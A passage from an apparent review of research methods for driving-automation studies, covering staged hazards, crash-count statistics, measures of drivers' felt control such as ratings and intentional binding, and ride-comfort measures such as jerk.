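Researchers must also decide what to record for drivers who never react, or who react before the hazard has properly begun. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 45 people drove through a simulated town with a system that controlled both steering and speed. At the end of the experiment, the system failed without warning to respond to a 10-kilometre-per-hour sign and a construction barrier 50 metres beyond it. The study assigned drivers who never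 intervened the longest possible reaction time, 5.79 seconds, and assigned those who hit the barrier a minimum time to collision of zero. It recorded no minimum time to collision for drivers who intervened before the sign.

That last rule leaves out the most careful drivers, who slowed down or took over early. One group of drivers had previously used a system that handled everything, and the other had used one that regularly asked them to take over. Among those who intervened after the sign or not at all, 8 of 19 in the first group (42%) and 4 of 15 in the second (27%) had a minimum below 1.5 seconds. With everyone counted, the figures are 8 of 22 (36%) and 4 of 23 (17%). The second group then looks less than half as likely to come close to a crash, because more of its drivers had acted early.

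### Staged hazards

Waiting for dangerous situations to arise by chance would take too long, so researchers stage them. Typical hazards include a car from the next lane cutting into a small gap in front of the participant and the automation failing without warning. Staging also makes the test fairer, because the computer can start the hazard at the same distance for everyone.

The drawback of repeating an event is that drivers learn to expect it. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers met an emergency vehicle three times and moved out of its way faster each time, even in the group that received no warnings. The researchers conclude that the first encounter probably best represents a driver new to the system.

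Repeated take-overs do not always visibly change how drivers behave. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* reports that drivers on public roads who had to take over four times did not significantly change how much they watched the road. The experiment did not measure how fast they responded, and drivers differed so much that a modest change in attention would have been hard to detect.

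Researchers have several ways to make hazards less predictable. In the motorcycle experiment, only some of the oncoming cars had a motorcyclist behind them, in random order. Even so, the drivers met 651 motorcyclists in 223 kilometres, about one every 340 metres, which is often enough that anyone would start to look out for them. Mole and colleagues repeated four failures six times each and mixed in 24 others that appeared only once, so participants could not know how urgent the next one would be. They still knew that their job was to catch failures. So did the drivers in George and colleagues' silent-failure experiment, who had received a warning beforehand.

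Nkusi and colleagues staged only one silent failure per person, about 19 minutes into the last of five drives. This comes closer to real surprise, but drivers' glances away from the road had become shorter again in that last drive, before the failure. The researchers suggest that participants may have expected something unusual in the final session.

The method also requires a lot of driving for each collision it records. Forty-five people each drove for 25 minutes on five occasions, about 94 hours in total, which produced 45 failures and three collisions. Two of the collisions were among the 22 drivers whose system had never issued a takeover request and one was among the other 23, far too few to compare the groups. Drivers who were used to takeover requests did react significantly faster (p = 0.039), but the researchers ran the two groups as separate studies several months apart, so other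 differences between the groups may have contributed.

### The overtaking study

*Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* (2022) illustrates these choices with a small experiment. Thirteen people repeatedly tried to overtake a truck travelling at 70 kilometres per hour on a straight two-way road. Each drove for about ten minutes with each of two systems, in varying order. The researchers told them to get as far as possible without an accident.

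The comparison system was an ordinary Level 2 system that kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed. It switched off when the driver turned the wheel with more than 3 newton metres of torque, and the driver pressed a button to switch it on again. The shared-control system handed over the steering more gradually, and only if there was enough time to overtake. If an oncoming car appeared, the system pushed the wheel back towards the right-hand lane, harder as the risk grew. It took over again automatically after the manoeuvre.

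The researchers staged four situations: no oncoming car, one far enough away to allow overtaking, one too close to allow it, and one so close that the driver had to abort immediately. They counted a time to collision below 0.5 seconds as a near miss.

| Outcome | Level 2 system | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1 | 1 |
| Near misses | 7 | 1 |
| Events with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds | almost 20% | about 2% |
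| Aborted attempts in which the car left its lane | almost 70% | 48% |

The crash counts are equal, but one crash each is too few to rule out a large difference in either direction. The counts also exclude a driver who slid off the road with the Level 2 system, which ended that session early and reduced the driving time.

The seven-to-one split in near misses looks more convincing but is not quite significant by the usual standard. If the systems were equally safe, so that each of the eight near misses was equally likely to happen with either one, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time. The researchers also write that near-miss thresholds generally lie between 0.5 and 1 second, and that they preferred 0.5 because it better captured the difference between the systems. Choosing a threshold for that reason tends to exaggerate the difference.

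The larger difference below 1.5 seconds suggests that shared control kept drivers further from oncoming cars, as its designers intended. It did not prevent the two crashes, both of which happened as the driver returned to the lane after passing the truck. The researchers suggest that the system should also control speed during overtaking.

### What zero crashes can rule out

A count of zero does not mean that the risk is zero. In the racing study, 29 people drove with the HCSF for ten minutes each, which makes 290 driver-minutes. They had almost no failures, but suppose they had none at all. If failures happen independently at a steady rate of r per minute, the probability of seeing none in 290 minutes is

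P(no failures) = e^(−290r)

This probability is 5% when 290r is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on r is about 3/290, or one failure per 97 minutes. If the true rate were any higher, an experiment of this size would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

This is the rule of three, which puts the upper bound on the event rate at about 3/n after n units of exposure with no events. To show that failures happen less than once in 1,000 minutes, researchers would need about 3,000 minutes without one, or 300 ten-minute sessions. For collisions, the relevant exposure is only the time spent near the other car. If that was a fifth of the 290 minutes, zero collisions would only rule out rates above about one per 19 minutes of close driving.

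The rule also works when the unit is a person. If none of 29 drivers fails, up to about 10% of similar drivers might still fail in a session of the same length.

### Comparing two crash rates

The precision of a comparison depends mainly on the number of events. If events are independent, a count typically varies from one experiment to the next by about its square root. A count of 60 varies by about 8, or 13%, and a count of 12 by about 3.5, or 29%.

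In a hypothetical experiment, two groups of 30 drivers are tested, and each driver drives for ten minutes, for a total of 300 minutes per group. Each group spends a fifth of that time, 60 minutes, near another car. Assistance halves the rate of both kinds of failure, from 0.2 to 0.1 per minute in which that kind of failure could occur.

| | Exposure per group | Unassisted | Assisted | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
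| Leaving the track | 300 minutes | 60 | 30 | about 0.002 |
| Collisions | 60 minutes | 12 | 6 | about 0.24 |

The count halves in both rows, but only the first reduction is statistically significant. Real counts would vary around these averages, so if researchers repeated the experiment many times, they would detect the halving in nearly nine out of ten attempts for track departures but in only about a quarter for collisions. The racing study also found a significant reduction in track departures but not in collisions, perhaps partly because exposure was short.

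### Several crashes by one driver

These calculations assume that every event is independent, which is rarely true. A driver who brakes too late at one bend will probably do so at the next, and someone who has just crashed may become flustered or more careful. Twelve crashes by one person therefore provide much less evidence about drivers in general than one crash each by twelve people.

The simplest count model, the Poisson model, assumes that counts vary between drivers only by chance, so their variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals their average. In the invented experiment, unassisted drivers left the track an average of twice each. If a few bad drivers caused most of these departures, the variance might be 6 instead of 2. If the variance were three times the average in both groups, the uncertainty would grow by a factor of √3 (about 1.7), and the p-value would rise from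 0.002 to about 0.07.

Several models allow for this. A quasi-Poisson model estimates the extra variation from the data and widens the uncertainty to match. A negative binomial model assumes that each driver has their own underlying crash rate. When the same people drive with several systems, researchers can use a mixed-effects Poisson model, which also links the drives by one person:

log(expected count) = log(exposure) + a + b × assistance + driver effect

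Here "assistance" is 1 with the system and 0 without it, and e^b is the crash rate with the system divided by the rate without it, so a value of 0.5 means assistance halves the rate. The driver effect is higher for people who crash often. George and colleagues used this kind of driver effect for their measurements, but not for crash counts.

Researchers can also calculate one rate per driver and compare the rates, which avoids treating each crash as a separate piece of evidence. But standard tests of averages work best on roughly bell-shaped data, and crash rates are often zero for most drivers.

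In the motorcycle experiment, the same 24 people drove with all six combinations of assistance and attention, but the researchers compared the combinations with a one-way analysis of variance, which is meant for unrelated observations. A model that accounts for the repeated measurements would probably confirm the difference in crashes, which was large. When drivers were distracted, crashes fell from 82% with the weakest assistance to 17% with the strongest. The difference in near misses was only just significant and might not remain so under such a model.

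## Measuring the feeling of control

A driver can finish a drive without crashing and still feel that the car was driving itself. Researchers mainly measure felt control by asking drivers about it, testing how they judge the time between an action and its effect, or calculating how much the system changed their inputs.

### Where the feeling comes from

Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, review the main explanations of the feeling of control. The comparator model was the leading one for decades. In this model, when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it predicts what the person will see, hear and feel as a result. The person feels in control if the prediction matches what happens, and a mismatch weakens that feeling. For example, a driver who turns the wheel left expects the view to swing right, and notices if it doesn't.

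The comparator model doesn't fully explain the feeling of control. People can feel that they control another person's movements if they hear instructions describing those movements just beforehand, even though their own brains sent no command. People also judge their control afterwards by the outcome. In one experiment described in the review, players steered a dot that responded to their key presses with a delay, which made the game very hard. When the computer ignored their wrong commands, they had less actual control but did better and felt more in control than when it carried out every command. Another group later replicated this result with players who knew about the help.

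Driver assistance can therefore weaken or strengthen the feeling of control. A correction that the driver notices should weaken it by creating a mismatch, while a better result should strengthen it. Wen, Kuroki and Asama suggest that the feeling of control in driving depends most on whether the car's movement matches the driver's intention, because drivers never predict a car's motion perfectly.

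### Asking people directly

Most researchers measure the feeling of control by asking drivers about it, either with a yes-or-no question or with a rating scale. The wording varies. George and colleagues asked whether drivers had "sufficient control", which someone could have while feeling that the car did most of the driving. Oh and colleagues asked whether drivers felt in control "throughout the race", so one bad moment could lower the answer.

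Ratings also have a bias that is hard to remove. Wen, Kuroki and Asama point out that people who notice different conditions tend to rate them differently, even if they felt equally in control in all of them. In many laboratory studies, for instance, ratings of control fall steadily as the delay between a key press and its effect grows, although people can still tell that they caused the effect. Answering a question also interrupts the drive, so researchers usually wait until the end and ask for one rating of the whole drive.

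Another problem is that a rating of control does not show who or what took the control away. In the racing study, a driver who skidded could agree that "the vehicle wasn't doing what I wanted" even without a filter. An unassisted novice might give 5 out of 5 for being in control but, because of two skids, 4 for the vehicle not doing what they wanted. Reversing the second answer gives a score of (5 + 2) / 2 = 3.5. A driver with a filter who never skids but feels some corrections might answer 4 and 3, which also gives 3.5, although software interfered only with the second driver.

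According to the comparator model, a skid itself reduces the sense of agency, because the car stops doing what the driver predicted. The statement may therefore be a fair measure of felt control but a poor measure of how much control the software takes away. This matters most when researchers compare a filter with unassisted driving, since the filter prevents many of the skids. Subtracting each person's score in an earlier unassisted session doesn't solve the problem, because the difference still includes the effect of preventing skids. The comparison between the two filters is more reliable, as their failure rates were similar. Researchers could separate the two causes by asking one question about the car sliding and another about the assistant changing the driver's commands.

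### Judging time instead of control

Psychologists have looked for ways to measure the feeling of control without asking people to judge their own control. The best known is based on intentional binding, the finding that an action and its effect seem closer together in time when the person acted voluntarily.

In the original procedure, a participant watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds. In one block of trials, they press a key whenever they like and report where the hand was when they pressed it. In another, they only hear a tone and report where the hand was when it sounded. In the other two blocks, the key press causes a tone a quarter of a second later, and the participant reports the time of the press in one block and of the tone in the other.

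Suppose someone judges the times of the press and the tone correctly when each happens alone, but places the press 15 milliseconds too late and the tone 45 milliseconds too early when the press causes the tone. The 250-millisecond interval then seems to last only 190 milliseconds, and the 60-millisecond difference is the binding effect. A simpler version doesn't use a clock and asks people how long the interval lasted.

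Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used the simpler version in an aircraft simulator. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in controlling an aircraft, watched a plane follow its route. When another aircraft appeared in the way, someone or something had to choose a new heading, enter it with a scroll wheel and press a button to carry it out. The researchers compared four levels of automation:

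| Level | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Computer | Person | Person |
| 3 | Computer | Computer | Person |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message saying whether the manoeuvre had worked then came 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the button press, and participants estimated the delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. At the highest level, where they pressed nothing, they estimated the delay after a light and a sound that marked the command. Each person did nine trials at each level and then rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

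The more the computer did, the longer the delay seemed and the lower the ratings were. Berberian and colleagues interpret the longer estimates as a gradual loss of agency. At the three lower levels, the delay always started with the same button press, so differences between them must come from what happened before the press. But the level of automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay, which the researchers attribute to a time window for binding that varies between tasks.

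The researchers also calculated, for each person, the correlation between time estimates and ratings across the four levels. It averaged −0.84, but this is not strong evidence that both measure the same thing, because a high correlation is easy to get with only four points. If ratings fall in equal steps and estimates rise at least a little at every step, the correlation must be −0.77 or stronger. Both measures changed with automation, but possibly for different reasons.

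Attention is one possible reason. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) note in *Intentional Binding* that people may notice less of the passing time when a task demands more attention. A participant who had just worked out a heading and dialled it in was busier than one who had only pressed a button, and might have judged the delay as shorter for that reason alone.

### Doubts about binding

Gutzeit and colleagues suspected that many binding experiments compare conditions that differ in more than agency, because people act in one and only watch in the other. They first ran such an experiment with 40 people and found the usual effect. They then had people press a button and see a symbol change colour in both conditions. In one condition, the press caused the change. In the other, the symbol had been changing colour all along, so the last change seemed likely to have happened anyway. People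 felt responsible only when the press caused the change, but the intervals they reproduced were equally compressed in both conditions.

Other experiments suggest the same thing. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, found no difference in binding between voluntary and passive movements, although both produced more binding than an outside event. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* reports equal binding in virtual reality with and without an intentional action when the visuals and timing matched. On this view, binding happens because people perceive two events as cause and effect, even if they caused neither event themselves.

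The question is not settled. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 75 studies, concludes that binding does depend on how voluntary the action is and is a reliable measure of agency. Those studies used the clock method, whereas Gutzeit and colleagues asked people to reproduce intervals, and the two methods may not measure the same thing. A meta-analysis also cannot remove a flaw its studies share. Gutzeit and colleagues mention a clock experiment in which the difference in binding between voluntary and involuntary movements disappeared once both were equally predictable.

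Even how people report an interval can change the result. Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026), in *Method matters*, tested people online and found that stating an interval in milliseconds often gave the opposite pattern to reproducing it with two key presses. When people who acted differed from people who only watched, the difference was the reverse of normal binding. The researchers attributed this partly to a poorly matched comparison condition.

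Researchers can also learn little about any one person from binding. The conference abstract *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* reports that 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another showed a shift in the wrong direction for either the action or the outcome. Nor does binding reliably correlate with ratings. In the virtual-reality study *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, the two measures were significantly correlated in only one of six combinations of delay and movement.

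Binding is also hard to measure in practice during driving, because it requires a single action, a delay and a single effect, repeated many times, while a driver steers continuously and sees the result almost at once. Wen, Kuroki and Asama note that adding a delay would disturb the driving. They suggest tracking the sense of agency during a drive through brain signals, gaze or the driver's control movements, but each of these also changes for reasons unrelated to agency.

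### The Tokyo braking experiment

Because of these obstacles, studies of felt control in driving still rely mostly on ratings. In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021) asked whether a system that did what drivers were about to do anyway could help them without reducing their sense of agency.

In an earlier simulator study by the same group, the software steered only when the car was leaving the road, yet drivers felt less in control than when they drove unaided. The difference was 0.60 standard deviations (Cohen's d = 0.60), which is usually considered medium-sized. Wen, Kuroki and Asama suggest that drivers could easily notice the system stepping in.

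For the 2021 experiment, the researchers recruited 19 men with an average age of 22. Each drove 40 trials in a simulator with a gaming wheel, pedals and three monitors. In every trial the participant drove at about 60 kilometres per hour until another car overtook, cut in 30 metres ahead and suddenly slowed to 28.8 kilometres per hour in the high-risk trials or 46.8 in the low-risk ones. An oncoming vehicle blocked the other lane, so the participant had to brake.

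In half of the trials, in random order, the system started to brake 100 milliseconds after the car ahead slowed. Drivers in a pilot test had needed about 700 milliseconds to reach the brake. The system could act for up to four seconds, but only while the participant's car was faster than the car ahead. The researchers did not tell participants about the system.

After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they felt over the car's speed and how well they had driven. The researchers also measured how steady the speed and the gap to the car ahead were. They measured this from four seconds after the car ahead slowed, by which time the help had ended, until the end of the trial.

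| Measure | With assistance | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Felt control over speed | No detectable change | 0.888 |
| Rating of own driving | Higher | 0.026 |
| Steadiness of speed afterwards | Better | below 0.001 |
| Steadiness of the gap afterwards | No detectable change | 0.122 |

Average ratings of control were above 5.1 in every condition. The reported statistics imply that ratings in assisted and unassisted trials differed by about 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval extending roughly half a standard deviation either way. A loss of felt control as large as the earlier 0.60 standard deviations is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a loss of 0.3 or 0.4.

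Wen and colleagues conclude that assistance preserves agency when it shares the driver's intention. The two experiments differ in this way, but they also differ in whether the system steered or braked, how long it acted and probably how noticeable it was. The 2021 experiment had no condition in which the system worked against the driver, so it could not test shared intention separately from these other differences. In the earlier study, a shared goal was not enough to preserve agency, since drivers whose car was leaving the road presumably also wanted to stay on it.

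The researchers also see the steadier speed as a sign that assistance might help people develop their skills. A simpler explanation is that the driver had less to correct, because the system had already brought the car smoothly to the speed of the one ahead. To show learning, the experiment would have had to test whether people drove better without assistance after practising with it.

Nobody crashed, with or without assistance. In the high-risk trials, the gap closed at 8.7 metres per second. A driver who reacted after 0.7 seconds and braked at the system's rate of about 5 metres per second squared would still have had some 16 metres left, compared with 22 metres with assistance. The emergency was too mild for the experiment to show whether assistance prevents crashes.

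### Accurate feeling or illusion

At that braking rate, the system had slowed the car by almost 11 kilometres per hour by the time a typical driver touched the pedal. That is about a third of the slowing needed in the high-risk trials and about four fifths in the low-risk ones. Participants still felt as much in control of the speed as when they did all the braking themselves, and they thought they had driven better. Wen and colleagues say participants did not realise the system had taken partial control.

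If the drivers were judging who slowed the car, their feeling of control was largely an illusion. But the car did what they wanted, and once it was slower than the car ahead, the system left the braking to them. Someone who takes "control" to mean that the car does what they want could reasonably give the same rating in both conditions.

It is also unclear whether drivers would keep this feeling of control if they knew about the help. People in the dot game did, but steering a dot is much simpler than driving. Drivers in the racing study saw an on-screen cue whenever a filter acted, and those with the gentler filter still did not feel significantly less in control than unassisted drivers. A direct test would repeat the Tokyo experiment but tell half of the participants about the help.

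The danger of this illusion depends on how drivers respond to it, and a sense of control may keep them attentive. Wen, Kuroki and Asama cite evidence that people pay closer attention to things they control, and that drivers using cruise control brake later in an emergency. Wen and colleagues describe a simulator study of automatic emergency braking in which drivers whose system missed half the hazards stayed the most engaged and finished without a collision, while many of those with more sensitive systems crashed.

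On the other hand, drivers who take credit for the system's reactions may overestimate their own ability to react. They might follow other cars more closely, or be unprepared when driving a car without the system. The Tokyo participants drove safely in the unassisted trials, but they had plenty of room and knew that a car would cut in every time.

Some evidence from outside driving suggests that feeling more in control is associated with taking more risks. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, had students inflate a simulated balloon that earned money with each pump but paid nothing if it burst. In one of their experiments, people felt less in control and took fewer risks as the computer took over more of the decision to start. In another, a more reliable warning system raised both felt control and risk-taking. The students risked only small sums of money, not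 a crash, and the link between felt control and risk-taking is a correlation, but the results are a reason not to assume that more felt control always makes people safer.

### A robot arm for comparison

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, studied people who knew that they were getting help. Shared autonomy is the roboticists' name for blending a person's commands with a computer's, much as in shared control of a car. Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to an object on a table. The direction in which the arm moved came from

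output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

When α was 0, the person steered the arm alone. When α was 1, the computer always steered it straight towards the object, but the joystick still set the speed, and the arm did not move unless the person pushed the joystick.

Participants used the robot arm to grasp a small can with α set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, without knowing the setting. Each time, they rated four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". The researchers reversed the answers to the one negative statement so that a higher score always meant a stronger sense of agency. As α rose, agency scores fell on all four statements and the arm's path became shorter. Across all trials, higher agency scores were correlated with longer, less efficient paths (r = 0.52).

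The person and the robot shared a goal here, so the result supports the idea that a shared goal is not enough to preserve the sense of agency. The robot changed the path people had chosen, whereas the Tokyo system did what drivers were about to do, but sooner. Wen, Kuroki and Asama describe a similar contrast in remote control of a construction machine. Operators kept their sense of agency when the system helped with the path, but lost much of it when the system only pursued the goal.

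The questions may have exaggerated the drop, however, because the researchers also asked after every pair of grasps which one had involved more assistance. Someone who has just thought about how much the robot helped may rate their control lower only because it seems logical. The Tokyo participants were not asked to compare assistance.

The correlation between agency and path length does not show that, with the same amount of help, people who took a longer path felt more in control, because α changed both. Collier and colleagues treat the correlation as a sign of a trade-off between agency and performance. The trade-off was not absolute, since some trials with a lot of assistance had nearly the shortest possible path and an agency score above the neutral point.

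When participants could set α with a dial, the mean setting was at or near 0.5 in 54% of trials; in 20% it was about 1, and in 5% it was 0. The dial started at 0.5 and participants did not change the setting in two thirds of the trials, so these figures are weak evidence of how much help people wanted.

### Measuring changes to the driver's input

Collier and colleagues also looked for a measure that a computer could calculate during the task without asking the user anything. They propose the angle between the direction the user commanded and the direction the arm moved. Larger angles tended to go with lower agency scores, but the blending formula almost guarantees this pattern. If the robot's command points 40 degrees away from the user's and both are equally strong, the angle is 0 degrees when α is 0, 20 degrees when it is 0.5 and 40 degrees when it is 1. More assistance therefore increases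 the angle, and it also lowers the ratings, so larger angles would go with lower ratings even if people never noticed the angle.

Input modification, the racing study's measure of how far the filter moved the driver's steering, throttle and brake, has a related problem. The researchers judged the HCSF partly by the size of its changes, but the HCSF chooses the smallest change that keeps the car safe, so this measure tends to favour it.

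The HCSF could still have scored worse than the LRSF in the racing study, because it keeps each change small but makes more of them. In the earlier example of a driver who forgets to brake, the HCSF adds an average of 42% braking over the six steps, compared with 33% for the LRSF. The HCSF's better average in the racing study is therefore some evidence of how the filters behaved with real drivers.

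Input modification does not measure how those drivers felt. It compares the car's input with what the driver did, while the sense of agency depends more on what the driver wanted. In the Tokyo experiment, the system braked while the driver's foot was still off the pedal. This would count as a large input modification, yet felt control did not detectably fall. In the Delft study, an exploratory analysis of shared control linked more conflict at the wheel with higher ratings of sufficient control. Drivers can also feel a loss of control when input modification is zero, such as when they skid without any filter.

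The ratings in the racing study are therefore better evidence about felt control than the input changes, even though the statement about the vehicle is ambiguous. It would be useful to check whether, among people who drove with the same filter, those whose inputs it changed most also felt least in control. The analysis would also have to account for how often each driver skidded or left the track, because drivers who make more mistakes need more corrections.

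## Measuring comfort

When a safety filter changes a driver's input, the car may lurch, which affects comfort as well as felt control. Researchers use "comfort" to mean three things: physical smoothness, freedom from motion sickness, and ease of mind about what the car is doing.

A smooth ride has no lurches, hard braking or sharp swerves, any of which can cause discomfort at once. Motion sickness builds up more slowly. De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, attribute it to prolonged low-frequency motion. Ease of mind depends on what the car seems to be doing, so a passenger can feel uneasy even on a smooth ride, for example while the car glides towards a parked lorry.

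Studies often mix these meanings. Peng, Wei and colleagues, in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, told participants that a comfortable driving style "does not cause any feeling of uneasiness or discomfort", which covers all three meanings. Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, asked drivers how comfortable they felt as a simple substitute for asking about trust, so their main interest was ease of mind. The racing study measured smoothness.

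Most comfort research also studies passengers, who cannot anticipate the car's movements as well as a driver can. Participants told de Winkel and colleagues that unpredictable motion was uncomfortable in itself. For a driver, a filter's corrections may be the only motion they don't expect.

### Calculating acceleration and jerk

Acceleration is the change in speed divided by the time it took, and jerk is the change in acceleration divided by the time it took. In this example, a driver presses the brake harder for one second and then holds it steady, while the computer records the speed every half second.

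| Time | Speed | Acceleration | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 20.0 m/s | | |
| 0.5 s | 20.0 m/s | 0 m/s² | |
| 1.0 s | 19.5 m/s | −1 m/s² | −2 m/s³ |
| 1.5 s | 18.5 m/s | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s³ |
| 2.0 s | 17.5 m/s | −2 m/s² | 0 m/s³ |

Jerk is zero in the last row, although the car is still braking, because the braking is no longer getting harder. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) combines the two steps into one formula, which for a car going straight is

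jerk ≈ (next speed − 2 × present speed + previous speed) / (time between readings)²

A turning car's sideways acceleration equals its speed squared divided by the radius of the bend. At 20 metres per second in a bend with a radius of 200 metres, the sideways acceleration is 2 m/s². If the driver takes one second to steer from a straight into this bend, the average sideways jerk is 2 m/s³.

Researchers then have to reduce thousands of values to one number, and an average can hide a brief uncomfortable moment. A minute of constant jerk at 0.5 m/s³ has the same average as 57 seconds without jerk and three seconds at 10 m/s³. Peng and colleagues instead used the highest value on each stretch of road because they expected people to notice peaks more.

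### Sampling and smoothing

Small errors in measured speed become large errors in jerk when readings are frequent. Suppose one speed reading in the table is wrong by 0.01 m/s. The formula doubles the present speed, so the jerk at that moment is wrong by 2 × 0.01 / 0.5², or 0.08 m/s³. With ten readings per second the error would be 2 m/s³, and with a hundred it would be 200 m/s³.

Researchers therefore smooth the data, but smoothing also removes real jolts. If a car goes from no braking to 2 m/s² of braking in 0.2 seconds, the true jerk is 10 m/s³. Averaging the acceleration over a moving one-second window before calculating jerk reduces the peak to 2 m/s³. Recording the acceleration only every half second also reduces the peak, to at most 4 m/s³.

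Differences in filtering make published jerk figures hard to compare. De Winkel and colleagues describe a study of everyday driving that found a 99th percentile for jerk of 2.6 m/s³ after smoothing the data with a one-second window. They suspect that the smoothing removed uncomfortable jolts. They also describe research on Swedish trains in which the jerk threshold for discomfort was 0.42 m/s³ with one pair of filters and 1.18 m/s³ with another.

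Simulators have less measurement noise because the computer calculates the car's motion. But when the software puts a crashed car back on the road, the sudden change of position looks like an enormous jerk, so researchers have to leave those moments out.

### Comfort limits

Recommended limits for jerk vary widely. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* uses 0.9 m/s³ in either direction. *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* (2025) mentions a braking limit of 2.5 m/s³, then adopts 1 m/s³ because experiments suggest that passengers tolerate less. De Winkel and colleagues cite a 1976 survey of public transport research that describes jerk above 2.94 m/s³ as unlikely to be acceptable.

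Official standards allow more. According to de Winkel and colleagues, ISO 22179, a 2009 standard for adaptive cruise control, caps braking jerk at 2.5 to 5 m/s³, depending on speed, but gives no experimental basis for these numbers. Peng and colleagues cite ISO 15622, a 2018 cruise control standard, and question whether such limits suit self-driving cars, since the person inside has less control.

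*Comfort by Construction* (2026) uses two profiles instead of a single limit. The normal profile is based on the thresholds of seated passengers, and the aggressive profile is based on the extremes of human driving. The driving software can choose only steering and pedal inputs that stay within the selected profile.

### Why more jerk can feel better

De Winkel and colleagues tested how acceleration and jerk affect discomfort. They seated 23 people in a moving simulator with their eyes closed and gave each of them 136 short pushes forwards, backwards and sideways. Participants rated the discomfort of each push relative to a reference push scored as 100. Afterwards they said which numbers they would call "excellent", "so-so", "terrible" and so on, so that the researchers could compare people who used the numbers differently.

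Acceleration affected comfort most. People typically rated forward pushes "so-so" or better up to 1.23 m/s² and "terrible" above 2.12 m/s², and they tolerated about 0.25 m/s² less when the push was sideways. These limits are probably too strict for someone who can see the road. In the researchers' recordings of city driving in The Hague, acceleration exceeded 2.2 m/s² about 1% of the time, and few people would call that share of a city drive terrible.

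Higher jerk, on the other hand, went with slightly less discomfort on average. The likely reason is that a push with the same peak acceleration but higher jerk is shorter. For a push that follows a sine wave,

duration = 2π × peak acceleration / peak jerk

Among the 18 people whose ratings depended on jerk, higher jerk reduced discomfort for 12 and increased it for six. At a peak acceleration of 1 m/s², a push lasts 1.6 seconds if the peak jerk is 4 m/s³, but only 0.8 seconds if it is 8 m/s³. Some participants said that very short pushes hardly bothered them, while others disliked the stronger kick. The experiment did not include the sudden onset of an emergency stop, and the researchers accept that higher jerk could make such events worse.

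Peng and colleagues also found that higher jerk along the direction of travel was associated with higher comfort. Their 24 participants rode through a simulated copy of a British road that had many bends but no sudden braking. Sideways acceleration had the strongest negative association with comfort. The researchers left sideways jerk out of this analysis because it was very strongly correlated with how abruptly the car began to turn, which was also associated with lower comfort.

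Jerk is a reasonable measure of abruptness but only partly captures discomfort. The racing study found lower average jerk with the HCSF than with the LRSF, but it combined all directions into one figure. This result would be easier to relate to discomfort if the study also reported acceleration, direction and how long each jolt lasted.

### Ratings after and during a drive

The simplest way to find out how a ride felt is to ask participants afterwards. But a single rating covers many different moments, and people may forget how they felt at each one.

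Ratings during the drive can link a feeling to an event. Peng and colleagues played a beep and the words "rate now" on each of 24 stretches of road, and participants called out a number from −5 to +5. Schwarz and colleagues had 20 drivers rate their comfort on a screen 18 times over a practice drive and two half-hour drives. Some were comfortable from the start, some became comfortable gradually over all three drives, and others started out less comfortable, improved and then levelled off. A single rating at the end could not have shown these patterns. However, the on-screen questions appeared only when nothing was happening, so they did not capture how people felt during takeover requests.

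Participants can also rate their comfort continuously by pressing a lever or similar device according to how they feel, without waiting for a question. The signal may lag behind the feeling, and someone who forgets about the lever may look comfortable. The method suits passengers better than drivers, who need their hands for steering, so spoken ratings at fixed points would be more practical in an experiment on shared control.

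### The TRUCE-AV dataset

*TRUCE-AV* (Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues, 2025) recorded comfort continuously and trust at discrete moments. Its 31 participants, aged 18 to 66, sat in a stationary simulator while the simulated car drove itself on two routes of 11 to 12 minutes each. Events included a pedestrian crossing, an unexpected truck overtaking, heavy rain with fog, and a sad podcast on the radio.

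Participants held a device with a lever, which they pressed gently when comfortable and firmly when uncomfortable. The device recorded their discomfort 300 times a second on a scale from 0 to 100. They also rated their trust from 1 to 10 whenever a pop-up appeared, which happened ten times on the first drive and seven times on the second. The car kept going while they answered.

Most ratings showed high trust and little discomfort. Lower trust was strongly associated with more discomfort, with a correlation of −0.73 on the first drive and −0.97 on the second. Bhalla and colleagues do not make clear whether they calculated these correlations across the 31 people or across the seven moments in the drive. A correlation across only seven moments would be much weaker evidence.

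The close relationship between comfort and trust is less surprising because participants had little physical discomfort to rate. The seat did not move, so they could not feel a rough ride. Few felt sick, with an average of about 1 on a scale from 0 (no problems) to 10 (vomiting). Their comfort ratings probably reflected mostly ease of mind, which is close to trust. The correlation might be much weaker in a real car, where a passenger can trust the system and still dislike how hard it brakes.

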